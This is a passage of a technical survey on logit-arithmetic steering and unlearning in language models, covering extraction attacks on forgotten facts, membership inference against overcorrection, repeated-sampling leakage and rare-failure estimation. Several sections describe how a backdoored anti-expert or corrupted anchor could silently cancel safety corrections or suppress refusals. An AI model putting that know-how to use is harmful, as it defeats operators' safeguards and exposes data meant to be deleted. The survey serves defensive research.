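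The retrained reference never learned these answers, so its overlap of about 0.4 must come from the hints, the question and ordinary phrasing. EASE, ULD and NPO all score well below it, so they suppress more than forgetting requires. GradDiff, another method that changes the weights, is closest to the reference in every column, although an average can match by accident. In another of the paper's examples, GradDiff still gave the full name of an author it was meant to forget when the question was reworded.

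The attacks also seem to have been weak. The paper tested four models in the same TOFU setting without hints, and the original versions all overlapped with the correct answers by at least 0.87. With hints, the original model's overlap was only 0.51 to 0.53, though the paper doesn't name the model it used. Unless the two experiments measured overlap differently, the hints made the original model recite the answers less closely, so they are a poor test of whether a prompt can raise the base model's preference above the correction.

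### Does the correction depend on the prompt?

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* explains the result by saying that logit subtraction is "template-invariant by construction", meaning that a prompt's framing can't affect the suppression. The method's formula doesn't support this. At every step, both assistants receive the same prompt and partial answer as the base model, so their logits can change with every word of the prompt. Only the two steering strengths are fixed, and nothing in the formula makes the changes in the assistants' logits match those in the base model's.

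A better explanation for EASE's result may be that the hints, which were true facts about a forgotten author, resembled the deletion assistant's training data. They could therefore have raised the probability that the assistant gave the answer, along with the base model's. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a hint raises the base model's log-odds from 2 to 10 but also changes the correction from −4 to −10 per unit of α. At α = 2 the corrected log-odds are −10, so the unwanted token is even less likely than before. An attack that raised the base model's log-odds without resembling the forget set would be a harder test.

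Another experiment in the paper suggests that framing does matter. It used 232 questions, each asking about one forgotten author and one retained author, with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as the base model. With the same base model, ULD's overlap with the correct answers to direct questions about forgotten authors was 0.28, well below the reference's 0.41. On the combined questions, it was 0.315, slightly above the reference's 0.282. The evidence is mixed, because ULD lost its advantage on overlap, the looser measure, but still copied fewer four-word sequences than the reference. EASE stayed below the reference on both measures.

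In one of these questions, the user asks which prize the fictional author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti won and for which book, and whether another author used a pseudonym. ULD's answer contained the memorized prize, the Prix Goncourt, and the memorized book. EASE's answer contained a different, made-up prize and book, and was correct about the other author.

The paper's limitations section is more cautious than its account of the attacks. It offers no guarantee against hostile prompts and leaves multi-turn conversations to future work.

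### When suppression itself gives information away

A system that suppresses more than the reference does can reveal what its operator wanted it to forget. Turani and colleagues tested their method with five membership inference attacks, which use a model's probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data. They scored each attack from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than chance. All five scored close to 1 before steering, and four fell to about 0.25 with steering.

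A score of 0.25 means the attack is wrong more often than random guessing, because the steering made the forgotten texts look less familiar than texts the model had never seen. An attacker who knows this can reverse every guess and score about 0.75, so the low score does not show that the defense worked.

EASE may have a similar weakness. On MUSE's news articles, its privacy score is 31.1, while the base model's is −98.7 and the ideal is 0. The change of sign suggests that EASE overcorrects. An attacker would need the probabilities to exploit this, and a service that returns only text doesn't provide them.

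### Attacks on the auxiliary model

An attacker could also tamper with an auxiliary model before the operator installs it, but none of the experiments in this section tested this. Chawla and colleagues mention only in their ethics statement that a misaligned anchor could steer the system toward harm.

A corrupted auxiliary model can shift the log-odds between two tokens by α(c_a − c_b), which has no upper limit because logits have none. A corrupted expert could spread a harmful habit the way the proxy tuning expert spread its answer format. A backdoored anti-expert would be harder to detect, because tests without its secret trigger would show nothing wrong. When the trigger appeared, the anti-expert could give every token the same score, which would cancel the correction.

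AlignBeam limits the anchor's weight by averaging probabilities, but it draws only from the anchor's 50 most likely tokens. A corrupted anchor could therefore exclude every token that would start a refusal. The anchor would control only the first few tokens, but those often determine whether the rest of the answer is a refusal.

The closest available experiment replaced AlignBeam's anchor with a version that had no safety training, which made it less cautious but not hostile. For Llama-3.1-8B, refusals on AdvBench fell from 94% to 69%, still far above the 17.5% without AlignBeam. Chawla and colleagues credit the remaining benefit to writing several drafts and choosing among them. Some of it may have come from the replacement anchor, since a related model, Qwen3-8B-Base, refused 92% of these requests by itself.

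Auxiliary models can also share the base model's weaknesses. SafeDecoding's expert and EASE's assistants are altered copies of the base model, so an attack that works on one may also work on the others. SafeDecoding's expert, however, resisted most of the attacks that worked on the model it came from. AlignBeam's anchor usually belongs to a different family from the base model, but the same anchor model also serves as the judge that chooses among the drafts. Without the judge, refusals by Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 19.7% to 18.7% on WildJailbreak and rose slightly on AdvBench, so the judge apparently caught little that the anchor had missed.

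All of these results come from attacks that weren't adapted to the defense. Chawla and colleagues used single prompts of up to 200 tokens and left adaptive attacks for later work. Xu and colleagues expect people to develop attacks aimed at SafeDecoding and propose choosing α and the number of corrected tokens at random to make the defense less predictable. Random settings wouldn't help against a prompt that gets a harmful answer from the expert itself.

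Adaptive attacks matter most for hosted services, where a user can't delete the auxiliary model but can keep rewording a request after seeing each reply.

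## Inputs unlike those the auxiliary models were trained on

A steered system can fail even when no one attacks it. Its correction depends on how the auxiliary models respond to a text, and developers train those models on a narrow sample, such as a few thousand questions about invented authors or a collection of online comments. Ordinary users write about subjects and in styles that the sample doesn't cover.

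If the auxiliary models assign similar probabilities to the next token, the correction is close to zero and the base model's output is almost unchanged, even if it contains the unwanted material. If their probabilities differ for reasons unrelated to the unwanted behavior, the correction distorts harmless text.

Suppose a company trains an anti-expert on questions and answers about a novelist and an expert on news articles. When a user asks for a poem about the novelist, both auxiliary models may assign a low probability to the novelist's birthplace as the next word in a poem, so the subtraction doesn't stop the base model from naming it. When another user asks a chemistry question, the anti-expert assigns a higher probability to the question-and-answer format than the expert does, so the subtraction penalizes a good answer for its format.

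### Questions about two authors at once

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* includes combined questions, each about a forgotten author and a retained one. They resemble ordinary requests, such as one for a fact sheet on two writers. The correction has to be strong for the part of the answer about the forgotten author and nearly absent for the rest. The table compares each system's answers with the correct answer about each author, using the same measures of overlap and copying as the tests with hints.

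| System | Overlap, forgotten author | Copying, forgotten author | Overlap, retained author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.374 | 0.225 | 0.255 |
| Retrained reference | 0.282 | 0.089 | 0.246 |
| EASE | 0.245 | 0.047 | 0.259 |
| ULD | 0.315 | 0.050 | 0.249 |
| NPO | 0.310 | 0.128 | 0.165 |
| GradDiff | 0.336 | 0.125 | 0.241 |
| SimNPO | 0.365 | 0.209 | 0.251 |

The scores are low because each answer covers two authors, while the measure compares it with a correct answer about only one. It is therefore better to judge each method by how far it moves from the base model's score toward the reference's. On overlap, ULD closes 64% of that distance, while EASE goes 40% past the reference. Neither loses anything on the retained author, but NPO does. In the paper's worked example, NPO refuses the first half of the question and never answers the second.

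In the same example, the correction also distorts text it should have left alone. EASE calls the forgotten author "Basil Mahfruz", although the question gives the name as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Asked elsewhere about a book in the vein of "The Town That Drowned", it refers to "The Town That Dreaded Sundown". A model with no training data about either could have copied both names from the questions. The deletion assistant learned these names along with the facts about them, so subtracting its logits probably penalizes the names wherever they occur.

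Rewording a question can also leave part of the answer uncorrected. One question in the paper asks for a leadership author whose father is a civil engineer, without naming the forgotten author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa. ULD answers "Hsiao Yu-Hsuan", and to a reworded question about the author's birth it answers "Hsiao Lin-Ying". Both answers change the given name but reveal the surname. EASE invents an unrelated name each time, while NPO, RMU and SimNPO give the forgotten name in full. These examples are selected, but the results of a larger test are consistent with them. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 200 answers from 0 to 5 by how much their meaning differed from the forgotten answer, and the averages were 3.0 for ULD, 4.4 for EASE and 4.6 for the reference.

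### What a small model can recognize

An auxiliary model can only make the right corrections on text similar to its training data. The trigram models in *Divergence Decoding* are an extreme case because they condition on only the last two tokens. That is enough to recognize a phrase from a MUSE news article but not to handle TOFU, where the right correction depends on an author's name that appeared in the question many words earlier. When a sequence is missing from its training data, a trigram model uses counts of shorter sequences, which contain little information about the subject.

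On the MUSE questions, the best steering strength was 10 for trigram models and 0.8 for a pair of neural models with 1.3 billion parameters. The two kinds score tokens on different scales, so these strengths aren't directly comparable. Still, a weak contrast needs a large multiplier, which also magnifies the parts of the contrast unrelated to the forget set.

Tripling the size of the neural auxiliary models from 1 to 3 billion parameters raised the linear version's best overall score on TOFU only from 0.78 to 0.79. On MUSE, going from 1.3 to 2.7 billion parameters helped noticeably more.

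On TOFU, the best α fell as the auxiliary models grew, which is expected if the difference between them approaches the difference between the deployed model and the reference. On the MUSE questions, it rose from 0.8 to 1.0. This may be because the MUSE anti-expert was trained only on the forget set and the expert only on the retain set, so the contrast between them also reflects every other difference between the two collections of articles. However, many values of α worked about equally well, so neither shift is strong evidence.

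Auxiliary models from other families did much worse on TOFU, and much of the loss was in ordinary answers. At α = 3, utility was 0.67 with OLMo auxiliary models and 0.93 with Llama ones, so strong steering alone can't account for the damage. More of the difference between the OLMo models' outputs must have been unrelated to the forgotten authors than was the case with Llama.

Some of the damage may come from translating between vocabularies. If an auxiliary model has a token "abcd", the software applies that token's correction to both "abcd" and longer tokens such as "abcde" in the base model's vocabulary. A penalty meant for a fragment of a forgotten name can therefore also affect unrelated words that begin with the same letters.

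### Choosing which neighbors to protect

Both of EASE's assistants train on retained examples that resemble the forget set, and the choice of these examples matters a lot. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on forgetting 5% of the TOFU authors. The retrained reference scores 0.98 on retained authors and 0.39 on forgotten ones.

| Retained examples used | Overlap, retained authors | Overlap, forgotten authors |
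|---|---|---|
| 40 most similar, from a pool of 200 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| 40 at random | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 40 least similar | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 10 most similar, from a pool of 200 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 80 most similar, from a pool of 200 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 40 most similar, from all 3,800 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

With the other five choices, the system could hardly answer questions about any of the authors. An operator who looked only at the last column might mistake this for better forgetting.

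*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* explains that a small set covers too little of the material near the forget set, a large one dilutes that material, and a large pool yields examples too close to the forget set. These effects could cause a gradual decline, but they don't readily explain a drop from 0.79 to 0.04 when the set grows from 40 to 80 examples. The experimenters used the default set's training schedule and both of its steering strengths for every set, so it is more likely that each set needs its own settings.

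Another experiment in the paper suggests that choosing different examples need not be disastrous. It used 40 examples typical of the whole retain set, none of them among the default 40. Overlap on retained authors fell only from 0.52 to 0.49, but forget quality dropped from 1.00 to 0.47.

Settings chosen for one kind of text don't always suit another. The paper also reports results for EASE on MUSE with both steering strengths set to 0.8, as is usual for TOFU, instead of values tuned for each collection. The score for knowledge of the forgotten news articles rose from 32.3 to 40.7, further from the reference's 31.7. For the Harry Potter books, it rose from 6.0 to 14.7, closer to the reference's 30.3.

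### Toxic text and the people it mentions

Even on text close to their training data, the auxiliary models may differ in how they treat a feature that merely accompanies the unwanted behavior. The clearest evidence is from research on toxicity. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, including GeDi, which combines the base model's probabilities with those of a smaller guiding model. They measured perplexity on harmless tweets in African-American English and on equivalent tweets in what they call White-Aligned English.

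Before any steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English tweets. This ratio rose to almost 400 as GeDi's steering strength increased. People who compared continuations of up to 30 tokens preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic only half as often when the prompt was in African-American English.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the bias to the labels on the training comments. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often mistake it for toxic language, and many genuinely toxic comments mention the minorities they attack. A model trained on the comments labeled toxic therefore learns to assign higher probability to both the dialect and words such as "gay" and "Muslim". Fine-tuning GPT-2's weights on nontoxic comments caused the same kind of harm, so the arithmetic isn't the source of the bias.

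They didn't test DExperts, but its auxiliary models learned from the same collection of comments. Subtracting one model's outputs from the other's cancels only what their training sets share, and the dialect appears more often in one set than in the other. At α = 2, the formula squares the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a harmless dialect word, so a small bias in the labels can become a large one in the output.

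The opposite problem arises with hateful text that contains none of the usual offensive words. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) reran DExperts on the smallest GPT-2 with α at 1.5. On ordinary web prompts, Perspective API rated every steered continuation as safe, compared with about 96% without steering. On prompts from ToxiGen, which express prejudice politely, it rated 98.5% of steered continuations as safe.

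The drop, which they describe as brittleness, is hard to interpret. Both figures are for the steered system, so the ToxiGen prompts may just be more provocative. They also allowed 30 tokens for each ToxiGen continuation instead of 20. The true rate could be worse than 98.5%, because toxicity classifiers are poor at recognizing implicit hatred.

### A correction that ignored its target

A steering method can improve a benchmark score even if its correction is almost unrelated to the unwanted behavior. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, found this in image-description models, which sometimes mention objects that aren't in the picture. Contrastive methods try to prevent these errors by running the same model again on a degraded input, such as a noisy copy of the image, and subtracting the resulting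 logits. The degraded run serves as the anti-expert because it is supposed to invent objects more often.

In one test, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appeared in an image. A useful correction would make "yes" less likely when that answer was wrong. The noisy-image method instead raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 3.3 for wrong answers and 3.6 for right ones, and it made "yes" more likely for 96.5% of the wrong answers. Two other ways of degrading the input separated right from wrong answers only slightly better.

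According to Bendre and colleagues, the model could still tell fairly well whether the object was there even with the degraded input, so that information was present in both runs and the subtraction largely canceled it. Adding the same constant to the log-odds of "yes" on every question gave an accuracy of 86.9%, higher than any of the three contrastive methods and the unsteered model's 85.5%.

They also replaced the correction with random noise of similar size while the model wrote captions. The table shows the percentage of captions that mentioned at least one object not in the image. "Greedy" means always choosing the most likely token, and the plausibility threshold excludes tokens less than a tenth as likely as the top one.

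| Way of writing captions | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% |
| Sampling with the plausibility threshold only | 53.4% |
| Noisy-image correction | 57.2% |
| Random noise in place of that correction | 51.4% |
| Correction from the least informative parts of the image | 51.8% |
| Random noise in place of that correction | 51.5% |
| Greedy, with no correction | 50.0% |

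Any gain over ordinary sampling seems to come from avoiding unlikely tokens, which the threshold does without a second run. The measure covers only 80 kinds of object, but that limit applies equally to every row.

These methods degrade a model's input, whereas DExperts and the unlearning systems train auxiliary models on different text, so the result doesn't apply directly to them. It still shows that a lower rate of bad outputs is weak evidence that a correction detects what is bad about them. The best TOFU results are stronger evidence because they are more selective than most of the toxicity results. Random noise would be unlikely to bring scores on forgotten authors close to the reference model's while leaving utility unchanged.

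### Other languages

*From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) tested DExperts with a multilingual base model, mGPT, and auxiliary models trained on comments in several languages. As in the original experiment, the score for each prompt was that of the most toxic of 25 continuations. Steering lowered this score by an average of 28% across six widely used European languages, with reductions ranging from 16% for Portuguese to 44% for Russian. The average reduction was only 12% for Arabic, Hindi and Korean, for which the training comments were translated from English.

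They compared DExperts with Goodtriever, which uses the same formula and the same α of 2. Goodtriever derives the added and subtracted scores from similar passages it looks up in stored collections of toxic and nontoxic text, instead of running auxiliary models. It achieved a 31% reduction in Arabic, Hindi and Korean, so the formula itself was not the limit in those languages. DExperts's disadvantage may be partly due to the low learning rate that Pozzobon and colleagues chose to keep its training stable, which they say weakened the steering slightly. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) likewise identifies good multilingual experts as the bottleneck for this kind of steering.

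Forgetting often fails to carry over from one language to another. In one experiment in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B learned facts in English, Chinese and Russian, then unlearned them in English. Its score for knowing the facts started at 97 in both English and Chinese, and fell by 93 points in English but only 9 in Chinese. Forgetting can also fail when only the script changes. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned authors from the TOFU benchmark in English passed the benchmark's test of forgetting in Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi's own script.

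Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) ran the widest test in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, covering 174 combinations of language and script. They tested three methods that change the weights, and stopped each one once it had removed about 95% of the excess knowledge in the language used for unlearning. RMU then removed at least 90% of it in only 18% of the other languages, SimNPO in 30% and GradDiff in 71%.

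A logit-offset system's performance in a new language depends on whether the anti-expert's knowledge transfers less well than the base model's. Skow and colleagues also measured how well newly learned facts carried over between languages. Training in one language raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.82 in that language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when the answer was too. If knowledge transfers equally well in both models, the correction shrinks along with the need for it. But small models are often weaker in less common languages. An anti-expert that had learned an author's birthplace in English might contribute almost nothing to an answer in Hindi, while the larger base model could still give the birthplace.

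### Longer texts

Real use can also differ from training in the length of the text. Most of the toxicity experiments generated only 20 or 30 tokens at a time. The EASE assistants for TOFU were trained on sequences of at most 350 tokens, or 250 for Llama 2, and a chatbot conversation can exceed that within a few replies. The assistants can process longer texts, but their training on retained material covered only short questions and answers.

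A long text also gives the base model information that the last question doesn't contain. If a user pastes in a chapter about a forgotten author and asks for a summary, the forgotten names and facts may belong in the answer. The retrained reference could repeat them from the chapter, but a deletion assistant that has memorized them might suppress them anyway, as EASE apparently did with the names in much shorter questions.

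## Repeated sampling and rare failures

A steered system can fail on a prompt that it has already answered harmlessly, because the software draws each answer at random. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

In the three-token example, steering at α = 2 left the unwanted token with a probability of 0.24%. A tester who samples once will almost certainly see a harmless token. The chance of drawing the unwanted token at least once passes 50% after about 290 samples and reaches about 91% after 1,000.

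Many benchmarks use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token instead of sampling. In the example, greedy decoding returns token A every time, whether the unwanted token's probability is 0.24% or, at α = 1, 10.7%. A greedy answer shows which token is most likely but not by how much.

A long run of harmless samples limits how high the failure rate p is likely to be, but it doesn't show that p is zero. If p is 3/N, the chance of seeing no failures in N samples is about 5%, so N harmless answers make a rate much above 3/N unlikely. For 1,000 answers that limit is 0.3%, which means a service that receives a million similar requests could still produce 3,000 failures.

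### Temperature and the cutting of unlikely tokens

The value of p depends on both the models and how the software samples. Most software has a temperature setting, T, and divides every logit by T before applying softmax. This also divides the log-odds between any two tokens by T. The table shows the effect on the three-token example at α = 2.

| Temperature | Log-odds of the unwanted token against A | Its probability | Chance of drawing it in 100 samples |
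|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −12 | 0.0006% | 0.06% |
| 1 | −6 | 0.24% | 21% |
| 1.5 | −4 | 1.6% | 80% |
| 2 | −3 | 3.9% | 98% |

Lowering the temperature helps only if a harmless token is already the most likely. On the prompt where the base model's preference left the unwanted token with a probability of 88%, a temperature of 0.5 raises that to 98%.

Top-p, another common setting, makes the same kind of cut as DExperts. It keeps just enough of the most likely tokens to reach a chosen total probability. In the example, A and B together have 99.8% of the probability, so a top-p of 0.99 discards the unwanted token, and it will never appear in any number of samples. DExperts cuts tokens before the correction, which can protect a token that the base model favors, while a cut made afterward removes tokens that the steering has made unlikely. But on the 88% prompt, a top-p of 0.8 would leave only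 the unwanted token.

An operator who relies on either setting has to keep users from changing it.

### Asking the same question 200 times

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn argue in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that greedy tests don't capture a model's whole output distribution and therefore misjudge what it can do. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for unlearning in *Leak@k*. They tested models after various unlearning methods had changed their weights, asked each model every question 200 times, and scored each answer for how much of the forgotten information it revealed.

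Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. If every score is 0 or 1, leak@k equals the formula at the start of this section averaged over the questions. They estimate it by calculating the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain a leak. For example, if one of the 200 answers leaks, 64% of the groups of 128 contain it.

On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues used a classifier to check whether each answer implied the correct one. They avoided word overlap, which many of the tests described earlier use, because most of a TOFU answer just repeats the question. One model's answer gave a fictitious author's genre as fantasy instead of historical fiction and still scored 0.8 out of 1 for overlap.

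The next table shows the share of questions with at least one leak after forgetting 10% of the authors. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, sampled at temperature 1 without excluding unlikely tokens. BLUR-NPO and LoUK are two other methods that fine-tune the model to forget.

| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained reference | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
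| GradDiff | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The retrained reference never saw these authors, yet it answered 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. Some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses, since a question about a writer's genre or a parent's job has few plausible answers. In the same paper's test on news articles, a retrained model correctly wrote that hackers had stolen "more than 100 gigabytes" of data in the most revealing of its 128 answers.

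The classifier's mistakes also accumulate. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers at random, it would flag at least one of 128 harmless answers for 72% of the questions.

The standard here is the reference's leak rate rather than zero. NPO exceeds that rate by 4 percentage points with one sample and by 12 with 128. BLUR-NPO stays below it throughout. LoUK starts far below the reference but nearly catches up by 128 samples and is still rising faster, so it would probably overtake the reference with more samples. LoUK also looks safer than BLUR-NPO with one sample but less safe with 128.

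Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, a method that samples the model repeatedly during training and adds any leaking answers to the forget set. They count its near-zero leakage as a success, and the model doesn't lose accuracy on the retained authors. But the leakage is also far below the reference level, and suppression beyond that level can itself reveal what the developer wanted the model to forget.

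### Why averages hide the problem

Sampling hardly changes the average leak rate. NPO leaked on 19% of the questions under greedy decoding, and 20.5% of its sampled answers leaked. But the results changed much more on individual questions. Where the greedy answer was safe, 10.7% of the sampled answers leaked, and where the greedy answer leaked, only 62.4% of the sampled answers did. These two changes nearly cancel in the average. A tester who used only greedy decoding would get the overall rate about right but would be wrong to call the other 81% of the questions safe.

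Applying the formula to an average p overestimates the share of prompts that will ever fail, because the rate varies so much from one question to another. If every question had the reference's average rate of 16.9%, about 95% of them would leak within 16 samples. The actual figure was 44.7%. Similarly, about one prompt in eight in the DExperts experiment led to a toxic continuation within 25 attempts, but we can't tell from this how many more would have done so within 1,000.

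Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with the number of samples, even at temperature 1. A value that low usually leaves only the most likely token, so the sampling is almost greedy. Without top-p truncation, leakage grew even at temperature 0.2.

Sampling one unlikely token can make the rest of a forgotten answer likely. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked an unlearned model what a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland and sampled 500 answers. In the two that leaked the forgotten price, £45.50, the model gave the "4" after the pound sign an average probability of 0.18, but the probability rose to 0.86 by the final "0". The version of δ-Unlearning that learned to decline questions probably has the same weakness, because it avoided starting the correct answer but still gave that answer a high probability.

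A system that steers every token has some protection against this. Once the "4" appears, a good anti-expert also assigns higher probability to the remaining digits, so the correction grows along with the base model's probability for them. If the anti-expert has learned the price less well than the base model, the correction will fall behind. Systems that correct only the first few tokens don't have this protection later in the answer.

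Leakage that doesn't grow with k isn't always a good sign. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested an NPO model on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. It scored 26%, about what guessing among four options would give, no matter how many times they sampled it. When asked for open-ended answers, it produced gibberish.

### Repeated sampling of a steered system

Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, ran a similar test with up to 1,000 samples per question. They used another language model to judge the answers and measured the share of questions with at least one leak. On TOFU, increasing the number of samples from 10 to 1,000 raised that share from 18.5% to 45.25% for SimNPO, from 7.25% to 18.75% for NPO, and from 0.25% to 1.75% for RMU.

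With a single ordinary query, SimNPO leaked on 2% of the questions and NPO on 4.75%. SimNPO's later increase didn't come only from resampling, because the repeated samples also used an attack prompt. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table above, since the models, prompts and judges differed. The results also include no retrained reference, so they don't show how many correct answers were guesses.

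*Divergence Decoding* provides more direct evidence about logit arithmetic. Its TOFU test used Rybak and colleagues' code and included a retrained reference. The distilled version, a single model trained to reproduce the linear version's output probabilities, matched the reference as the number of samples grew. The paper describes the linear and rank-based versions, which still run the auxiliary models, only as competitive.

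Matching the reference over many samples is much stronger evidence than a harmless greedy answer, because it also tests less likely answers. But the distilled model apparently did better than the system it was copying, which is odd because a perfect copy would leak exactly as often as the original. Any advantage must come from what the copy failed to reproduce, so the result supports the distilled model more than it supports the arithmetic.

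### Estimating failures too rare to count

Direct sampling takes a lot of work when failures are very rare. To see about ten failures at a rate of 1 in 100,000, a tester needs to draw a million samples and have each one judged. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) reduce this work by making the failure common, measuring how often it then occurs, and extrapolating back to the rare rate.

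The main example is Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to write safer code for comparing secret tokens. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time such a test takes can reveal part of the secret. Two thousand samples usually contain no failure, either before or after the fine-tuning, so they can't show whether the fine-tuning helped.

ALE starts by exaggerating the difference between the two versions, as model diff amplification does. Let M be the model before the safety fine-tuning and N the model after it. For each token i, let d(i) = ln p_M(i) − ln p_N(i). The amplified model has the probabilities

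ln p_α(i) = ln p_M(i) + α·d(i) − ln Z_α

where Z_α makes the probabilities add up to one. At α = −1 this is the fine-tuned model, at α = 0 it is the earlier one, and a positive α continues past the earlier model in the direction of more failures. The formula is the same as for subtracting an anti-expert without an expert, except that the safer model is now the one being subtracted.

Z_α is the same for every token, so the log-odds between any two tokens are linear in α, as with DExperts. The logarithm of the failure rate need not be linear, even when the failure is a single token. In the three-token example, the unwanted token's log-odds against A fall by the same amount for each unit of α, but its probability falls by a factor of 8 between α = 0 and 1, by 45 between 1 and 2, and by 53 between 2 and 3. The log-probability falls at a nearly constant rate only once the token is rare.

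The failure rate for whole texts is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that count as failures. These probabilities may change with α at different rates, and each generation step has its own Z_α, which also changes with α. A straight line is therefore an approximation that has to be checked by experiment.

### Choosing where to measure

ALE needs a value of α at which failures are common but the line hasn't started to flatten. Counting failures at many values to find it would require much of the sampling that ALE is meant to avoid. Reichherzer and colleagues instead measure how far the amplified model is from M by the KL divergence between their distributions over whole answers. They can compute this from the two models' token probabilities without judging any answers, and 128 samples at each value of α are usually enough.

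Suppose amplification changed only how often the model fails. If q is M's failure rate and P the amplified model's, the divergence would be

D = P·ln(P/q) + (1 − P)·ln((1 − P)/(1 − q))

When every answer fails, P is 1 and D equals −ln q, so the level at which D stops rising gives a rough value for q. A plateau at 9.2, for example, means q is about 1 in 10,000. The equation then gives an approximate P for every α.

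Amplification also changes how the model words its answers, so these values aren't reliable as failure rates. ALE uses only the shape of the curve. It finds the last stretch where the logarithm of the approximate rate rises steadily and measures at the upper end of that stretch. In the main example, this method gave α = 4.5 without using which answers had failed.

### Extrapolating back

ALE then draws 1,024 new samples at the chosen α, and an automatic check labels each as a failure or not. In the main example 124 failed, a rate of 12%. To extend a line from that point, ALE also needs its slope. For a particular failing text, the rate at which its log-probability changes with α is

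G = Σ_t [ d(y_t) − E_α(d) ]

where y_t is the token at step t and E_α(d) is the average of d over the tokens the amplified model could have chosen at that step. Reichherzer and colleagues prove that the average of G over all failing texts, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. The failures in one batch therefore provide an estimate of the slope, s, as well as the rate. If α* is the chosen value, the estimated rate at another value β is

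P(β) ≈ P(α*) · exp((β − α*)·s)

With a measured rate of 12% and a slope of, say, 1.6, the estimate would be about 1 in 11,000 for the earlier model and 1 in 55,000 for the fine-tuned one.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 such estimates against direct counts, some of which took more than 100,000 samples. Of the estimates, 29 were for short expressions and 12 were for complete functions from a security benchmark. ALE was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of the 41 cases, at rates down to about 1 in 100,000. The typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.4. That is accurate enough to detect a tenfold drop in a failure's rate from fine-tuning, but not a 20% drop.

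The least accurate estimate, for a function that reads a data file, was about eight times too low. In the direct count, all eight failing programs read the file the safe way but didn't handle an error properly. Few programs of this kind appeared among the amplified failures, so ALE had mostly measured a different kind of mistake.

Importance sampling, an older technique, is more exposed to this problem. It uses the same batch but weights each failure by the ratio of its probability under the target model to its probability under the amplified one. It doesn't need a straight line, and it was often the more accurate method when the amplified failures included the right programs. When they didn't, it could miss almost all of the failure rate. On one function its estimate was about 1% of the true rate, while ALE's was 31% too high.

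ALE's immediate predecessor, logit-path extrapolation, counts failures at several values of α between a model and a less safe variant and fits a line through the results. With about 1,000 labeled samples for each method, a four-point line was typically off by a factor of 2.1 and ALE by a factor of 1.35. ALE also needs unlabeled samples to choose α.

The evidence for ALE comes from one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The method gives no estimate if more than half of the amplified samples fail. On one benchmark task where this happened, extrapolating anyway would have overestimated the two rates by factors of 11 and 71.

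### Applying ALE to an anti-expert

Reichherzer and colleagues studied failures suppressed by fine-tuning, not by an anti-expert. The mathematics also applies to anti-experts, because the combined system's log-odds are also linear in α and the result about the slope holds for any correction of this form. An operator who runs a system at α = 2 could lower α until failures became common, measure them there and extrapolate back to α = 2. This would need no extra model, since the operator already has all the logits.

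Nobody has tested whether the estimate would be accurate. It would require the failures at low α to resemble those at full strength, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Lowering α mostly brings back failures that the correction was preventing well. Failures on disguised requests hardly depend on α, because the auxiliary models barely recognize those requests.

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is disguised as in the earlier example, where each unit of α lowers the unwanted token's log-odds by 0.5 instead of 4. At α = 4, a tester extrapolating from ordinary requests would predict about one failure in a million. But the disguised requests would fail half the time, so the overall rate would be about 1 in 2,000. The tester would see a failure within a few samples of a disguised request, but could sample ordinary requests thousands of times without seeing one.

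## Changing the weights instead

Steering can fail in all of these ways because the base model still has everything it learned, and the correction doesn't always mask it. Changing the weights instead produces a single model, with no auxiliary model to lose or delete. But most of these methods also target the model's outputs. They train the model until it stops writing the unwanted text, which it can do without losing the underlying knowledge. Relearning tests are the best way to find out whether that knowledge is gone.

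### How preference training hides toxicity

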